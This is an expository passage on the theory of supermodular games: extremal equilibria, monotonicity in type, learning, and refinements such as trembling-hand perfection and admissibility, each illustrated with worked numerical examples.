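Order-theoretic arguments like Tarski's also describe the equilibria between the least and the greatest. Vives and Vravosinos report that the pure equilibria of a supermodular game form a complete lattice, so for any two of them there is a smallest equilibrium that is at least as high as both.

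### When the extremal equilibria are monotone in type

Nothing in the proof ranked a player's types, so it does not show that higher types take higher actions. Van Zandt and Vives (2007), in *Monotone equilibria in Bayesian games of strategic complementarities*, prove that the least and greatest equilibria are both monotone in type under two further conditions:

- Each player's payoff has increasing differences between the player's own action and everyone's types.
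- Players with higher types hold higher beliefs about the others' types, in the sense of *first-order stochastic dominance*. With one opponent whose type is a number, this means that a higher type assigns at least as much probability to the opponent's type exceeding any given level.

Affiliation, a strong form of positive correlation, implies the condition on beliefs. The condition also holds when types are independent, because beliefs then do not vary with type.

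The proof is by induction on the steps of the iteration. At the start all types take the same action, so the strategies are weakly monotone. Now suppose that the others' current strategies are monotone. With the others' types and actions held fixed, a player with a higher type gains more from a high action. The player also expects the others to have higher types, which may also raise the gain, and therefore to take higher actions, which raises it by strategic complementarity. So the player's lowest best response does not fall with type, every profile in the sequence is monotone, and the limit is too.

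Without the condition on beliefs, the result can fail even with payoffs as simple as those in the investment game. Suppose chance picks one of two pairs of types, (0.4, 1.2) or (−0.2, 0.6), and assigns the types in the pair to the two players at random. A player of type 0.4 knows that the other player has type 1.2 and will invest, so investing pays 0.4. A player of type 0.6 knows that the other has type −0.2 and will stay out, so investing would lose 0.4. In the only equilibrium, type 0.4 invests and type 0.6 does not.

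The condition on payoffs has to cover the others' types because a player's own type carries information about them. Suppose the gain from investing rises by 1 for each unit of a player's own type and falls by 2 for each unit of the other player's type. If the two types are always equal, a player with a higher type is less willing to invest. This would not happen with independent types, because a player's own type would carry no information about the other's.

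Van Zandt (2010), in *Interim Bayesian Nash equilibrium on universal type spaces for supermodular games*, drops both conditions and still obtains a least and a greatest equilibrium, though they need not be monotone. The result places no restrictions on the set of types, and every type plays a best response in these equilibria, not just almost every type. In the game with two pairs, the iteration from the bottom brings in type 1.2, then type 0.4, and stops at the equilibrium just described.

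Even when both of Van Zandt and Vives's conditions hold, equilibria between the least and the greatest need not be monotone in type. Suppose the two players always have the same type, either 0.4 or 0.6. Investing only at 0.4 is then an equilibrium, because at each type a player does best by matching the other. It lies between "never invest" and "always invest", as Vives notes any such equilibrium must.

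Under their two conditions, Van Zandt and Vives also show that the extremal equilibria do not fall when beliefs shift towards higher types. In the five-type game, if a probability of 0.1 moves from type −0.2 to type 1.2, the iteration from the top stops at p = 0.9, because type 0.15 now gains 0.05 from investing. Investment in the greatest equilibrium is then 0.2 higher than before. In the least equilibrium, the same types invest as before, so p rises only from 0.3 to 0.4.

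We can also compare types without first assigning them an order. Kunimoto and Yamashita (2018), in *Order on Types based on Monotone Comparative Statics*, call one type higher than another if it is more optimistic about the state of the world, more optimistic that the others are optimistic, and so on at every level. They show that, under some regularity conditions, the higher type takes an action at least as high as the lower type's in both the least and greatest equilibria of every supermodular game. They prove the converse by constructing a single game, in which players in effect report their beliefs at every level, where the ranking of actions fails whenever the ranking of beliefs does.

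### Rationalizable play, correlated play and learning

The least and greatest equilibria also limit what players can do when they are not in equilibrium. Suppose it is common knowledge that no player uses a strictly dominated action. In the five-type game, this narrows the range of p first to between 0.2 and 0.8 and then to between 0.3 and 0.7, the same numbers as in the two iterations, after which only type 0.5 can still choose either action.

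Suppose the others' strategies are at least as high as some profile x, and let a be a type's lowest best response to x. Any action below a does strictly worse than a against x and, by increasing differences, against any higher profile. Each round of the iteration from the bottom therefore eliminates all actions below the new profile. By the symmetric argument, each round from the top eliminates all actions above the new profile.

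Milgrom and Roberts (Theorem 5) prove that in a supermodular game, the lowest and highest strategies to survive this elimination are the least and greatest equilibria. The same bounds hold for *rationalizable* strategies, which players can justify using only common knowledge of the game and of everyone's rationality, and for *correlated equilibrium*, in which a shared random device privately recommends an action to each player and following the recommendation is always a best response. The bounds hold because both concepts exclude the actions that are eliminated and allow the two extremal equilibria.

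If there is only one pure equilibrium, no other rationalizable or correlated behaviour is possible. Cohen and Li extend the bounds to a version of rationalizability for private information. In this version, a type may hold any belief about how the others' actions are correlated with the state of the world, as long as the belief fits the type's information and involves only actions that have not been eliminated.

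The result also makes uniqueness easier to prove, because it is enough to show that the least and greatest equilibria coincide. Milgrom and Roberts do this for price competition under several standard forms of demand, taking logarithms of profits and, for one form of demand, of prices too. Suppose the least equilibrium had lower prices than the greatest, and take the firm whose price differs most between them. For these demand functions, a rise in the firm's own price lowers its marginal profit by more than equal rises in all its rivals' prices would increase it. Its marginal profit would therefore be lower in the high-price equilibrium than in the low-price one. But its marginal profit must be at least zero in the high-price equilibrium, or it would charge less, and at most zero in the low-price equilibrium, or it would charge more. This is a contradiction, so the two equilibria must be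 the same.

Players who learn from experience also end up within the bounds. Milgrom and Roberts call a learning process *adaptive* if, for any date, players eventually choose only actions that they could justify by play since that date. An action is justified if no other action would have done better against every combination of opponents' actions within the range of recent play. Players meet this very weak requirement if they respond to the previous round, respond to average past play, or update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

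In a finite supermodular game, any adaptive process eventually keeps play between the least and greatest equilibria. Players may not need to know each other's payoffs or how many opponents they have. If they experiment and pick the action that has done best on average, their play stays within these bounds except on the isolated occasions when they are experimenting.

However, learning does not always lead to an equilibrium. Suppose player 1 of the five-type game starts with the plan from the high equilibrium and player 2 with the plan from the low one. If each plays a best response to the other's previous plan, they swap plans in every round and never coordinate. According to Vives, play rises steadily to an equilibrium if every player's lowest best response to the initial profile is at least as high as their initial action.

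### How the extremes respond to incentives

Suppose that in the five-type game, the government pays a subsidy of s to anyone who invests. A type then gains from investing when t + p + s exceeds 1.

| Subsidy | p in the least equilibrium | p in the greatest equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 1 |

With a subsidy of 0.25, type 0.5 invests even if only the top two types of the other player do. This raises p to 0.7, so type 0.15 invests too. The smaller subsidy is not enough to start this sequence when best responses are iterated from the lowest actions.

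Milgrom and Roberts prove more generally that if a change in the environment never reduces any player's gain from higher actions, neither extremal equilibrium falls. In each round of the iteration, the lowest best responses are at least as high as they were before the change, so their limit is too. The theorem does not cover the equilibria in between. With a subsidy of 0.1, the middle equilibrium falls from p = 0.5 to p = 0.4, because type 0.5 now needs less encouragement from the other player to be indifferent.

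Vives gives a formula for how much feedback amplifies the change when actions adjust smoothly. Near a stable equilibrium, the total effect is the direct effect divided by 1 minus the slope of the best response. In the uniform game with b = 0.5, the slope is 0.5, so feedback doubles the direct effect. A subsidy of 0.1 would lower a player's cutoff from 0.5 to 0.4 if the other player did not react, but the equilibrium cutoff falls to 0.3 because both players react to each other.

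### When the high equilibrium is best for everyone

With strategic complements, a player gains more from taking a high action when others take high actions, but others' high actions do not necessarily make the player better off. To ensure that they do, the game must also have *positive spillovers*, which means that a player's payoff does not fall when others raise their actions. Milgrom and Roberts show that it is enough to check this when the player takes the lowest action.

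If no player's payoff from the lowest action falls when others act higher, the greatest equilibrium is the best one for everyone and the least is the worst. The payoff from a player's low-equilibrium action is the payoff from the lowest action plus the gain from moving up from there. When the others move from a low equilibrium to a high one, the first part does not fall by assumption, and the second does not fall because of increasing differences. The player could therefore keep the low-equilibrium action and do at least as well as before, and the high-equilibrium action is at least as good as that because it is a best response.

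The investment game meets the condition because the lowest action, staying out, always yields a payoff of 0. In Milgrom and Roberts's pricing game, all firms prefer the equilibrium with the highest prices. Customers, who are not players in the game, presumably prefer lower prices.

The ranking reverses if each player's payoff from the highest action falls as others raise their actions. In a bank run, for example, let withdrawing be the high action. A depositor who withdraws is more likely to find the bank empty if many others have withdrawn, so the low equilibrium is better for all depositors.

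Players can also disagree about which equilibrium is best. When a new technology competes with an old one, those whom the old technology served badly prefer the equilibrium with the most adoption, and those whom it served well prefer the one with the least. Milgrom and Roberts also discuss two oil companies with neighbouring tracts and private geological reports. Each would like the other to drill first and reveal whether there is oil. The game has strategic complements only if drilling early is the high action for one company and the low action for the other. Each company prefers the equilibrium in which the other drills early most often, and that equilibrium is the other's least favourite.

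Even in the best equilibrium, players may earn less than they could, because they ignore the benefit that their actions bring to others. In the five-type game, a player expects to earn 0.315 in the high equilibrium before learning their type. If both players could commit to always investing, each would expect 0.5. But this is not an equilibrium, because a player of type −0.2 would lose 0.2 by investing.

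Players may also fail to reach the best equilibrium. Milgrom and Roberts consider managers who all want to maximise the same firm's profit and whose decisions are complements. The most profitable combination of decisions is an equilibrium. But if there are other equilibria, managers who adapt to one another may settle on a worse one, even though their interests don't conflict.

### Biased inference and weaker assumptions

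The iteration also works for some players who misjudge what others' actions reveal. Auction winners often overpay because they fail to consider that winning means the other bidders probably had less favourable information. Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin modelled such players in 2005. A *cursed* player correctly predicts how often others will take each action, but treats those actions as unrelated to the state of the world.

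Cohen and Li illustrate this with an entry game. The state is good with probability 3/4 and bad with probability 1/4. Player 1 knows the state and participates only if it is good. Player 2 decides whether to enter without knowing the state. Player 2 gets 0 from staying out. The payoff from entering is 1 if player 1 participates; otherwise, it is −1 in the good state and −5 in the bad state.

An ordinary player 2 realises that player 1 will be absent only in the bad state. Entering is therefore worth 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−5) = −0.5, so player 2 stays out. A cursed player 2 also expects player 1 to be absent a quarter of the time, but values entering alone at its average payoff over both states, 3/4 × (−1) + 1/4 × (−5) = −2. Entering then seems to be worth 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−2) = 0.25, so player 2 enters.

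In Eyster and Rabin's *cursed equilibrium*, all players reason like this and correctly predict how often others take each action. Cohen and Li's *cursed rationalizability* doesn't require correct predictions. It repeatedly eliminates actions that are not a cursed player's best response to any belief about the remaining actions. In general, this can allow much more than cursed equilibrium does. In a betting game they construct, everyone declines to bet in the only cursed equilibrium, but cursed rationalizability rules out only dominated actions.

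With strategic complements in every state, however, the lowest and highest cursed-rationalizable actions form cursed equilibria. This is because a cursed player acts like an ordinary player whose payoffs are averages over the possible states. Averaging preserves increasing differences, so the usual iteration applies to the averaged game. The same holds for partly cursed players. The bounds can differ completely from those for ordinary players, as in the entry game, where cursed players must enter and ordinary players must stay out.

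Tarski's theorem requires every set of strategies to have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound, and sets of randomised strategies often lack them when actions have several parts. Suppose an action has two parts, each either 0 or 1. Strategy A mixes equally between (0, 0) and (1, 1), and strategy B mixes equally between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Strategy C, which mixes equally between (0, 0) and (1, 0), is lower than both A and B, and so is strategy D, which mixes equally between (0, 0) and (0, 1). But neither C nor D is lower than the other, and no strategy lower than both A and B is higher than both C and D, so A and B have no greatest lower bound.

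In *Monotone Comparative Statics without Lattices* (2019, revised 2026), Che, Kim and Kojima show that these bounds need not be unique. It is enough that every set has some upper bound with no smaller one and some lower bound with no larger one, and that rising and falling chains have limits. They prove a version of Tarski's theorem under these conditions and use it to show that the extremal pure equilibria bound all the mixed ones, even when payoffs are discontinuous. Their methods cover the simplest model of price competition, in which the firm with the lowest price serves the whole market and a firm's profit drops abruptly when a rival undercuts it. They also apply to games with trembles, in which players cannot avoid randomising.

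## Perfect equilibrium: what small mistakes rule out

The least and greatest equilibria can depend on players being certain of what the others will do. In Yildiz's game with t = 0, for example, both players investing is an equilibrium, but a player who saw even a small chance of the other staying out would stay out too. Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, proposed a test that discards such equilibria. In this test, players occasionally *tremble*, meaning they take an action they did not intend, and every intended action must remain optimal when the others tremble. Selten thought an equilibrium was hard to interpret unless "the possibility of mistakes is not completely excluded" (quoted by He and colleagues).

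In 1965 Selten had used the word "perfect" for a different test, a use he called premature in the abstract of the 1975 article. That test, now known as subgame perfection, requires players' strategies to form an equilibrium in every part of the game that could be played as a game of its own. It rules out no equilibria here because the only such part of a game of incomplete information is the whole game, as Wolitzky notes in *Equilibrium Refinements* (2024).

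### The definition

He and colleagues state the trembling test for Bayesian games with finitely many actions. A strategy is *completely mixed* if every type plays every action with positive probability. Let g be a profile that gives each type a single action. The profile is *perfect* if there is a sequence of completely mixed profiles g¹, g², g³, … with two properties, which must hold for every player and almost every type:

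- The probability that the type plays its action in g tends to 1 along the sequence.
- From some point in the sequence onwards, that action is a best response to the others' completely mixed strategies.

A *perfect equilibrium* is a Bayes–Nash equilibrium that is perfect. Every perfect profile is an equilibrium, because an action that does at least as well as any alternative against all the later profiles in the sequence also does at least as well against their limit.

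The second property may start to hold at different points for different types. Take the uniform game with b = 0.5 and c = 0.75, where a player who faces a cutoff of 0.5 gains t − 0.5 from investing. Suppose that with probability ε the other player ignores the plan and acts at random, investing nine times out of ten. This raises p from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.4ε, and the gain from investing to t − 0.5 + 0.2ε. Type 0.49 still prefers to stay out if ε is below 0.05, but type 0.499 does so only if ε is below 0.005. No single ε is small enough for every type below 0.5, but the definition requires only that each of these types has some ε small enough for it.

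The definition also requires only one suitable sequence, so the test is easier to pass than it may sound. The middle equilibrium of the five-type game passes it under Wolitzky's version of the definition for randomised strategies. In that equilibrium, p = 0.5 and type 0.5 invests half the time. Suppose every type takes the wrong action with probability ε. The two lowest types then invest too often and the two highest too rarely. Each pair has a total probability of 0.3, so the errors cancel, p stays at 0.5 and no type wants to change its plan. Almost any other pattern of trembles would make type 0.5 prefer one action to the other, so an equilibrium can be perfect without being stable.

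Wolitzky calls an equilibrium *truly perfect* if the intended actions remain optimal under all sufficiently small trembles. This would be a more demanding test, but some games have no truly perfect equilibrium. In his example, player 1 chooses a row, player 2 chooses a column, and each cell lists player 1's payoff first:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| M | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| U | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
| D | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

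Player 1 always does best with U, and player 2 gets 2 from either column against U. Player 2 strictly prefers L if player 1 trembles to M more often than to D, and strictly prefers R if D is the more common mistake, so no strategy for player 2 is optimal in both cases.

This game has strategic complements if we rank M below U, U below D, and L below R. As player 1 moves from M to U to D, player 2's gain from choosing R instead of L rises from −1 to 0 to 1. Player 1's gain from moving to a higher-ranked row is also at least as large against R as against L. The least equilibrium is (U, L) and the greatest is (U, R). Both are perfect, because player 1's trembles can favour M, which supports (U, L), or D, which supports (U, R).

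### A game where only the low equilibrium survives

He and colleagues give a simple example in which only one of the two extreme equilibria is perfect. Two players each choose 0 or 1. Both get 1 if both choose 0, and otherwise both get 0. Each player's private type is drawn independently from a uniform distribution on [0, 1] and does not affect payoffs.

| | Other plays 0 | Other plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
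| Payoff from playing 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Payoff from playing 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gain from playing 1 instead of 0 | −1 | 0 |

The gain from the higher action rises from −1 to 0 when the other player moves up, so the game has strategic complements.

Let q be the probability that the other player chooses 0, averaged over that player's types. Playing 0 gives a payoff of q, and playing 1 gives a payoff of 0. If either player chooses 0 with positive probability, every type of the other player strictly prefers 0, and then every type of the first player does too. So "all play 0" is an equilibrium. The only other possibility is that both players choose 0 with probability zero. Every type is then indifferent, so "all play 1" is also an equilibrium. There are no others, even among strategies that randomise or depend on type.

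"All play 1" is not a perfect equilibrium. In any completely mixed profile, the other player chooses 0 with positive probability, and however small that probability is, 0 is the only best response. If the other player chooses 0 once in a million games, a player who sticks with 1 loses only a millionth of a unit on average, but perfection requires exact optimality, so even that loss rules out the equilibrium.

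"All play 0" is perfect. He and colleagues show this with the sequence in which every type plays 0 with probability 1 − 1/m and 1 with probability 1/m, for m = 3, 4, 5 and so on. Against this, playing 0 gives a payoff of 1 − 1/m and playing 1 gives 0. Any other sequence of trembles would also work, since q is positive in every completely mixed profile, so the equilibrium is also truly perfect.

### The same game with the labels swapped

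Swapping the labels gives a game in which both players get 1 if both choose 1 and 0 otherwise. The game still has strategic complements, but now the greatest equilibrium, "all play 1", is perfect and the least, "all play 0", is not.

When t = 0, Yildiz's game has the same incentives as the original example, so perfection rules out "both invest". When t = 1, it has the same incentives as the relabelled example, so perfection rules out "both stay out".

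Perfection does not favour the equilibrium that is better for the players either. In the original example, the surviving equilibrium happens to give both players a higher payoff. But suppose each player gets an extra 2 whenever the *other* player chooses 1. Players cannot affect their own bonus, so the gains in the last row of the table do not change. Both players now get 2 when all play 1 and only 1 when all play 0, yet perfection still keeps only "all play 0".

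In each equilibrium that fails, players use a weakly dominated action. In the original example, playing 1 never does better than playing 0, and it does worse if the other player chooses 0. He and colleagues prove that, with finitely many actions, a best response to a completely mixed profile is never weakly dominated. If an alternative weakly dominates an action, switching to it never lowers the player's payoff and raises it against at least one strategy of the others. Completely mixed opponents put some weight on everything they could do, so the switch strictly raises the player's expected payoff.

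With a continuum of types, the proof must also allow for opponents' types trembling at different rates, which can be arbitrarily close to zero. He and colleagues set aside the types that play some action with probability 1/m or less. As m grows, the total probability of these types shrinks to zero, so they cannot cancel the gain.

This result depends on the kind of game. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, note that it fails for the version of perfection used in games with successive moves. There, a player who moves more than once must allow for their own later mistakes as well as other people's. In the Bayesian games considered here, each type acts only once. (The result can also fail when there are infinitely many actions.)

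### A few types who always play 0

A small share of types who want to play 0 has the same effect as trembles. In the original example, suppose that types below 0.01 get a bonus of 2 for playing 0. Playing 0 is then strictly dominant for them, so they do it in every equilibrium. All other types might face one of these players, so their q is at least 0.01 and they strictly prefer 0 as well. "All play 0" is therefore the only equilibrium, even though nobody makes mistakes.

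Adding types who always play 1 does not force the ordinary types to play 1. If types below 0.01 get the bonus for playing 1 instead, there are two equilibria. In one, everybody plays 1. In the other, the ordinary types play 0 and earn 0.99 on average. If 1% of types always play 0 and another 1% always play 1, the ordinary types must again play 0, because the first group gives them a strict reason to do so and the second only makes playing 0 less profitable.

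The unusual types can have small bonuses. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, describes a 1973 model in which John Harsanyi added small private disturbances to every player's payoffs to explain randomised strategies. A player may follow a definite rule, but opponents cannot predict the action because they cannot see the disturbance.

A simple version of these disturbances also eliminates "all play 1". Suppose each player gets an extra εy for playing 1, where y is private and uniform between −1 and 1, and ε is less than 0.5. Playing 0 is strictly dominant for the half of types with negative y, so q is at least 0.5 for every player. Playing 1 instead of 0 then gains a player at most ε − 0.5, which is negative, so every type plays 0.

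### Why trembles preserve complementarity

Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean (2014), in *On equilibrium refinements in supermodular games*, build trembles into the rules of a game. Each player chooses an intended action and carries it out with probability 1 − δ. With probability δ, the player instead takes an action drawn at random from a fixed distribution that gives every action positive probability. They prove that if the original game is supermodular, so is every game perturbed in this way.

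With two players and the same δ for both, the proof is short. Let Δ(b) be a player's gain from moving up from a to a′ when the other player actually plays b, and let D be the average of Δ over the other player's trembles. If the other player intends b, the gain from intending a′ instead of a is

(1 − δ)[(1 − δ)Δ(b) + δD].

The first factor appears because a player's intention matters only if the player carries it out. When the other player raises their intended action from b to b′, the gain changes by

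(1 − δ)²[Δ(b′) − Δ(b)].

This is not negative, because Δ does not fall when the other player moves up. Trembles weaken the complementarity but cannot reverse it.

In the original example, suppose δ = 0.1 and a trembling player chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, so D = −0.5. The gain from intending 1 is 0.9 × (−0.9 − 0.05) = −0.855 if the other player intends 0, and 0.9 × (0 − 0.05) = −0.045 if the other player intends 1. The game still has strategic complements because the gain rises with the other player's intention. But both gains are negative, so intending 0 is now strictly dominant.

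With more players, the same argument applies to each combination of players who might tremble, and averaging over the combinations preserves the result. If actions have several parts, the perturbed payoff must also be supermodular in the player's own action. This condition is met because the supermodularity inequality holds whatever the others do, and so holds on average, and the player's own trembles add the same amount to both sides.

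Every perturbed game is supermodular, so each has an equilibrium in pure strategies. We can therefore choose one pure equilibrium from each game in a sequence where δ shrinks to zero. With finitely many actions there are finitely many profiles, so some profile x appears infinitely often. In each game where x appears, every player's action in x is a best response to others who intend to play x but sometimes tremble. These trembles vanish as δ shrinks, so x is a perfect equilibrium. Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean also prove that a pure perfect equilibrium exists in supermodular games with infinitely many actions and in some with discontinuous payoffs.

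Their games have no private information, but the argument carries over to Bayesian games with finitely many types if we treat each type as a separate player. For a continuum of types, He and colleagues prove that a perfect equilibrium monotone in type exists, using trembles that do not depend on type.

Iterated best responses can find these equilibria. In Yildiz's game with t = 1, the iteration that starts from the bottom stopped at "nobody invests" because of a tie. In the perturbed game, the other player sometimes invests by mistake, which makes investing strictly better, so the iteration moves up to "both invest".

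Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean point out that, outside supermodular games, it takes stronger conditions to ensure that the perturbed games have equilibria than to ensure that the original game has one. Even a small finite game can have a pure equilibrium but no pure perfect one. An example is matching pennies, where the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 1, with a third action, C, added for each player. If the other player chooses C, every action pays 0. If the other chooses heads or tails, C pays −1. Both choosing C is the only pure equilibrium. But a player who tosses a fair coin to choose between heads and tails gets 0 on average whatever the other does, so tossing the coin weakly dominates C. The only perfect equilibrium is for both players to toss their coins.

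### The objection from exact ties

In the original example, "all play 1" fails only because playing 0 and playing 1 pay exactly the same when the other player chooses 1. Suppose that both players get r, rather than 0, when both choose 1. If r is −0.001, "all play 1" is not an equilibrium at all, because each player would switch to 0. If r is 0.001, it is a strict equilibrium, and it is also perfect. To see this, suppose the other player trembles to 0 with probability ε. Playing 1 pays (1 − ε)r and playing 0 pays ε, so 1 remains the best response if

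ε < r/(1 + r).

For r = 0.001, this means ε must be just under 0.001. The trembles in the definition eventually become smaller than any positive number, so the equilibrium is perfect. Perfection rules out "all play 1" only when r is exactly zero.

A theorem of Harsanyi's, which van Damme presents, generalizes the objection. In almost all finite games in normal form (a list of strategies and the payoffs from each combination), every equilibrium is *regular*, which implies that it moves continuously when payoffs change slightly. "Almost all" means that payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution would produce an exception with probability zero. In a regular equilibrium, each player uses every best response with positive probability. A pure regular equilibrium therefore leaves each player with only one best response, so it is strict and survives small trembles. If payoffs were drawn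 at random in this way, the probability that perfection would discard any pure equilibrium would be zero.

One reply is that real players' mistakes are not vanishingly rare. If each player chooses the other action by mistake 1% of the time, "all intend 1" is an equilibrium of the perturbed game only if r is at least 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101, so an r of 0.001 is too small. On this view, an exact tie is just the extreme case of an incentive too weak to outweigh rare mistakes. But this reply defends a test with a fixed rate of mistakes, whereas Selten's test lets the rate go to zero.

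A better reply is that the rules of many games create exact ties. Suppose a committee of two adopts a proposal only if both members vote for it. Each member privately values the proposal at some positive amount and gets 0 if it fails. With "yes" as the high action, the incentives are like those of the relabelled example. Both voting no is an equilibrium, because a single yes vote changes nothing, but any tremble towards yes destroys it. Changing how much the members value the proposal does not break the tie. To do that, one would have to make a member's payoff depend on *how* the proposal failed. (It might, of course. If voting yes takes even slightly more effort than voting no, both voting no is strict and survives.)

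Van Damme warns that Harsanyi's theorem may be of limited value for games with successive moves, since their normal forms typically contain ties. Suppose a firm decides whether to enter a market, and the incumbent plans whether to fight or accommodate it. The entrant gets 0 if it stays out, −1 if it enters and the incumbent fights, and 1 if it enters and the incumbent accommodates. The incumbent gets 2 if the entrant stays out, −1 from fighting and 1 from accommodating. If the entrant stays out, the incumbent never carries out its plan, so both plans give it 2. Changing the 2 to 2.001 would raise both payoffs equally, so the tie would remain.

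This game also has strategic complements, with entering and accommodating as the high actions. In the low equilibrium, the entrant stays out because the incumbent plans to fight. In the high one, the entrant enters and the incumbent accommodates. If the entrant might enter by mistake, accommodating is strictly better for the incumbent, so the low equilibrium is not perfect. No small change in the payoffs from the three possible outcomes would make it perfect.

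Auctions have payoff ties for a similar reason, although first-price auctions generally do not have strategic complements. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, while losers pay nothing, so a bidder who is certain to lose is indifferent between all losing bids. In an example from He and colleagues, bidder 1's value is uniform between 0 and 5 and bidder 2's is uniform between 7 and 8. Bids are whole numbers from 0 to 8, and a random draw settles equal bids. In one equilibrium, bidder 1 always bids 5 and bidder 2 always bids 6. Bidder 1 loses and gets 0, as with any other bid below 6. Bidder 2 wins and has no reason to bid less, because a bid of 5 would win only half the time.

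Bidding 5 is a bad choice for bidder 1 if bidder 2 might make a mistake. If bidder 2 accidentally bids 0, a bidder 1 with a value of 3 wins with a bid of 5 and loses 2. A bid of 0 would have won half the time, for an average gain of 1.5. Whatever bidder 2 bids, bidder 1 can't profit from bidding 5 and can't lose money by bidding 0, so perfection rules out this equilibrium.

Requiring perfection also lowers the price. Every bid of 5 or more is weakly dominated for bidder 1, so in a perfect equilibrium bidder 1 bids at most 4. Bidder 2 can then win for certain with a bid of 5 and has no reason to bid 6. The seller gets at most 5 in any perfect equilibrium, compared with 6 in the equilibrium that perfection rules out.

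He and colleagues also cite Philip Reny's observation about uniform-price auctions of several units, where all winners pay the same price. One bidder can bid very high for every unit while everyone else bids zero, and this is always an equilibrium in weakly dominated strategies. But in an all-pay auction, losers also pay their bids, so a bidder who is certain to lose strictly prefers to bid nothing.

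## Weakly dominated actions and the equilibria that avoid them

In a game with finitely many actions, no perfect equilibrium uses a weakly dominated action. We can also impose this requirement directly by calling an equilibrium *admissible* if almost no type plays a weakly dominated action. Admissibility is easier to check than perfection because it requires only comparing the payoffs from each type's actions, without considering trembles. It also rules out fewer equilibria.

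### What perfection adds

An equilibrium of a finite two-player game is perfect exactly when neither player's strategy is weakly dominated (Weibull, 2013, *Finite games in normal form, part II*). The argument by Weibull and colleagues shows that a perfect equilibrium contains no weakly dominated strategy. For the converse, suppose neither player's equilibrium strategy is weakly dominated. Player 1's strategy must then be a best response to some strategy r of player 2 that gives every action positive probability. It is also a best response to player 2's equilibrium strategy, so it remains optimal if player 2 follows the equilibrium with probability 1 − ε and r with probability ε. So r supplies the trembles, and the same argument works for player 2.

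This equivalence concerns whole strategies, and a strategy can be dominated even if none of its actions is. *A general definition of perfect equilibrium* (Flesch, Kops and colleagues, 2025) gives a symmetric game that shows the difference. The game has strategic complements when arranged as below.

| Own action | Other plays low | Other plays middle | Other plays high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 0 | 0 |
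| Middle | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| High | 0 | 0 | 4 |

In one equilibrium, both players toss a fair coin to choose between low and high. Neither action is weakly dominated, so the equilibrium is admissible. But the coin toss gives expected payoffs of 2, 0 and 2 against low, middle and high, while middle gives 2, 1 and 2. Middle therefore weakly dominates the coin toss. The equilibrium is not perfect, because any chance that the other player chooses middle by mistake makes the coin toss worse than middle.

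With three players, even pure equilibria can be admissible without being perfect. Let player 3 choose 0, 1 or 2 and get 0 regardless. Players 1 and 2 each choose between 0, which pays 0, and 1, which pays an amount that depends on player 3:

| | Player 3 plays 0 | Player 3 plays 1 | Player 3 plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1's payoff from action 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Player 2's payoff from action 1 | −2 | 0 | 1 |

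The game has strategic complements, and in one equilibrium player 1 chooses 0 while players 2 and 3 choose 1. Nobody plays a weakly dominated action, since player 1's choice is better if player 3 plays 0, and player 2's is better if player 3 plays 2. But 0 remains optimal for player 1 only if player 3 mistakenly plays 0 at least twice as often as 2, and 1 remains optimal for player 2 only if player 3 mistakenly plays 2 at least twice as often as 0. No trembles satisfy both conditions, because each mistake would have to be at least twice as likely as the other.

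If players 1 and 2 are treated as two equally likely types of one player, the game has only two players and still has an equilibrium that is admissible type by type but not perfect. This does not contradict Weibull, because the player's plan as a whole is weakly dominated. Swapping the two types' actions raises the player's expected payoff by 0.5 if the opponent plays 0 or 2, and leaves it unchanged if the opponent plays 1.

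Correlation is another obstacle when there are three or more players. An undominated action is a best response to some joint distribution of the others' actions, which may be correlated, but players tremble independently. Suppose that switching to another action gains a player nothing if neither opponent trembles, gains 1 if exactly one does, and loses 1 if both do. The original action is undominated because it does better when both tremble. But if each opponent trembles 1% of the time, exactly one trembles about 2% of the time and both only 0.01% of the time, so the player does better by switching.

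Perfection is also much harder to check. Testing an action for weak dominance is a linear programming problem, which computers solve quickly. *Trembling hand perfection is NP-hard* (Miltersen, 2008) proves that with three players it is NP-hard to decide whether a given pure equilibrium is perfect, so no fast general method exists unless P = NP. Miltersen suggests that this arguably counts against the concept. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of hard problems, lists a sharper result by Hansen, who showed that the question is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. These results concern three-player games in general, and the problem might be easier with strategic complements.

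### Both extremes can fail

In the binary game of He and colleagues, admissibility discards one of the two extreme equilibria. With three actions, it can discard both. Let two players each choose 1, 2 or 3, with these payoffs:

| Own action | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 | Other plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

If the other player plays 1, 2 or 3, a player gains 0, 1 or 1 respectively by moving from 1 to 2, and −1, −1 or 0 by moving from 2 to 3. Neither gain falls as the other player's action rises, so the game has strategic complements. Each action is a best response to itself, so "both play 1", "both play 2" and "both play 3" are all equilibria.

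Action 2 weakly dominates action 1, doing better against 2 and 3, and weakly dominates action 3, doing better against 1 and 2. Only the middle equilibrium is therefore admissible. It is also strict, and so perfect. The low, middle and high equilibria are the only ones, because a player strictly prefers 2 unless the other is certain to play 1 or certain to play 3. Adding private types that do not affect payoffs would change none of this.

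If no player has two actions that pay the same against every profile, an equilibrium of a finite game in which everyone takes their lowest action is admissible only if it is strict. Suppose it is not strict, so some player has a higher action that pays the same in equilibrium. By increasing differences, the higher action does at least as well against everything else the others could do, so it weakly dominates the lowest action. The same argument, with the order reversed, applies when everyone takes their highest action.

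The five-type investment game has no such ties, so its least and greatest equilibria are both admissible.

Klaus Kultti and Hannu Salonen proved in 1997 that admissibility cannot discard every equilibrium of a supermodular game. According to Sobel (2019), in *Iterated weak dominance and interval-dominance supermodular games*, they showed that such a game always has a least and a greatest undominated equilibrium in pure strategies. In the three-action game, these are the same equilibrium, in which both players play 2.

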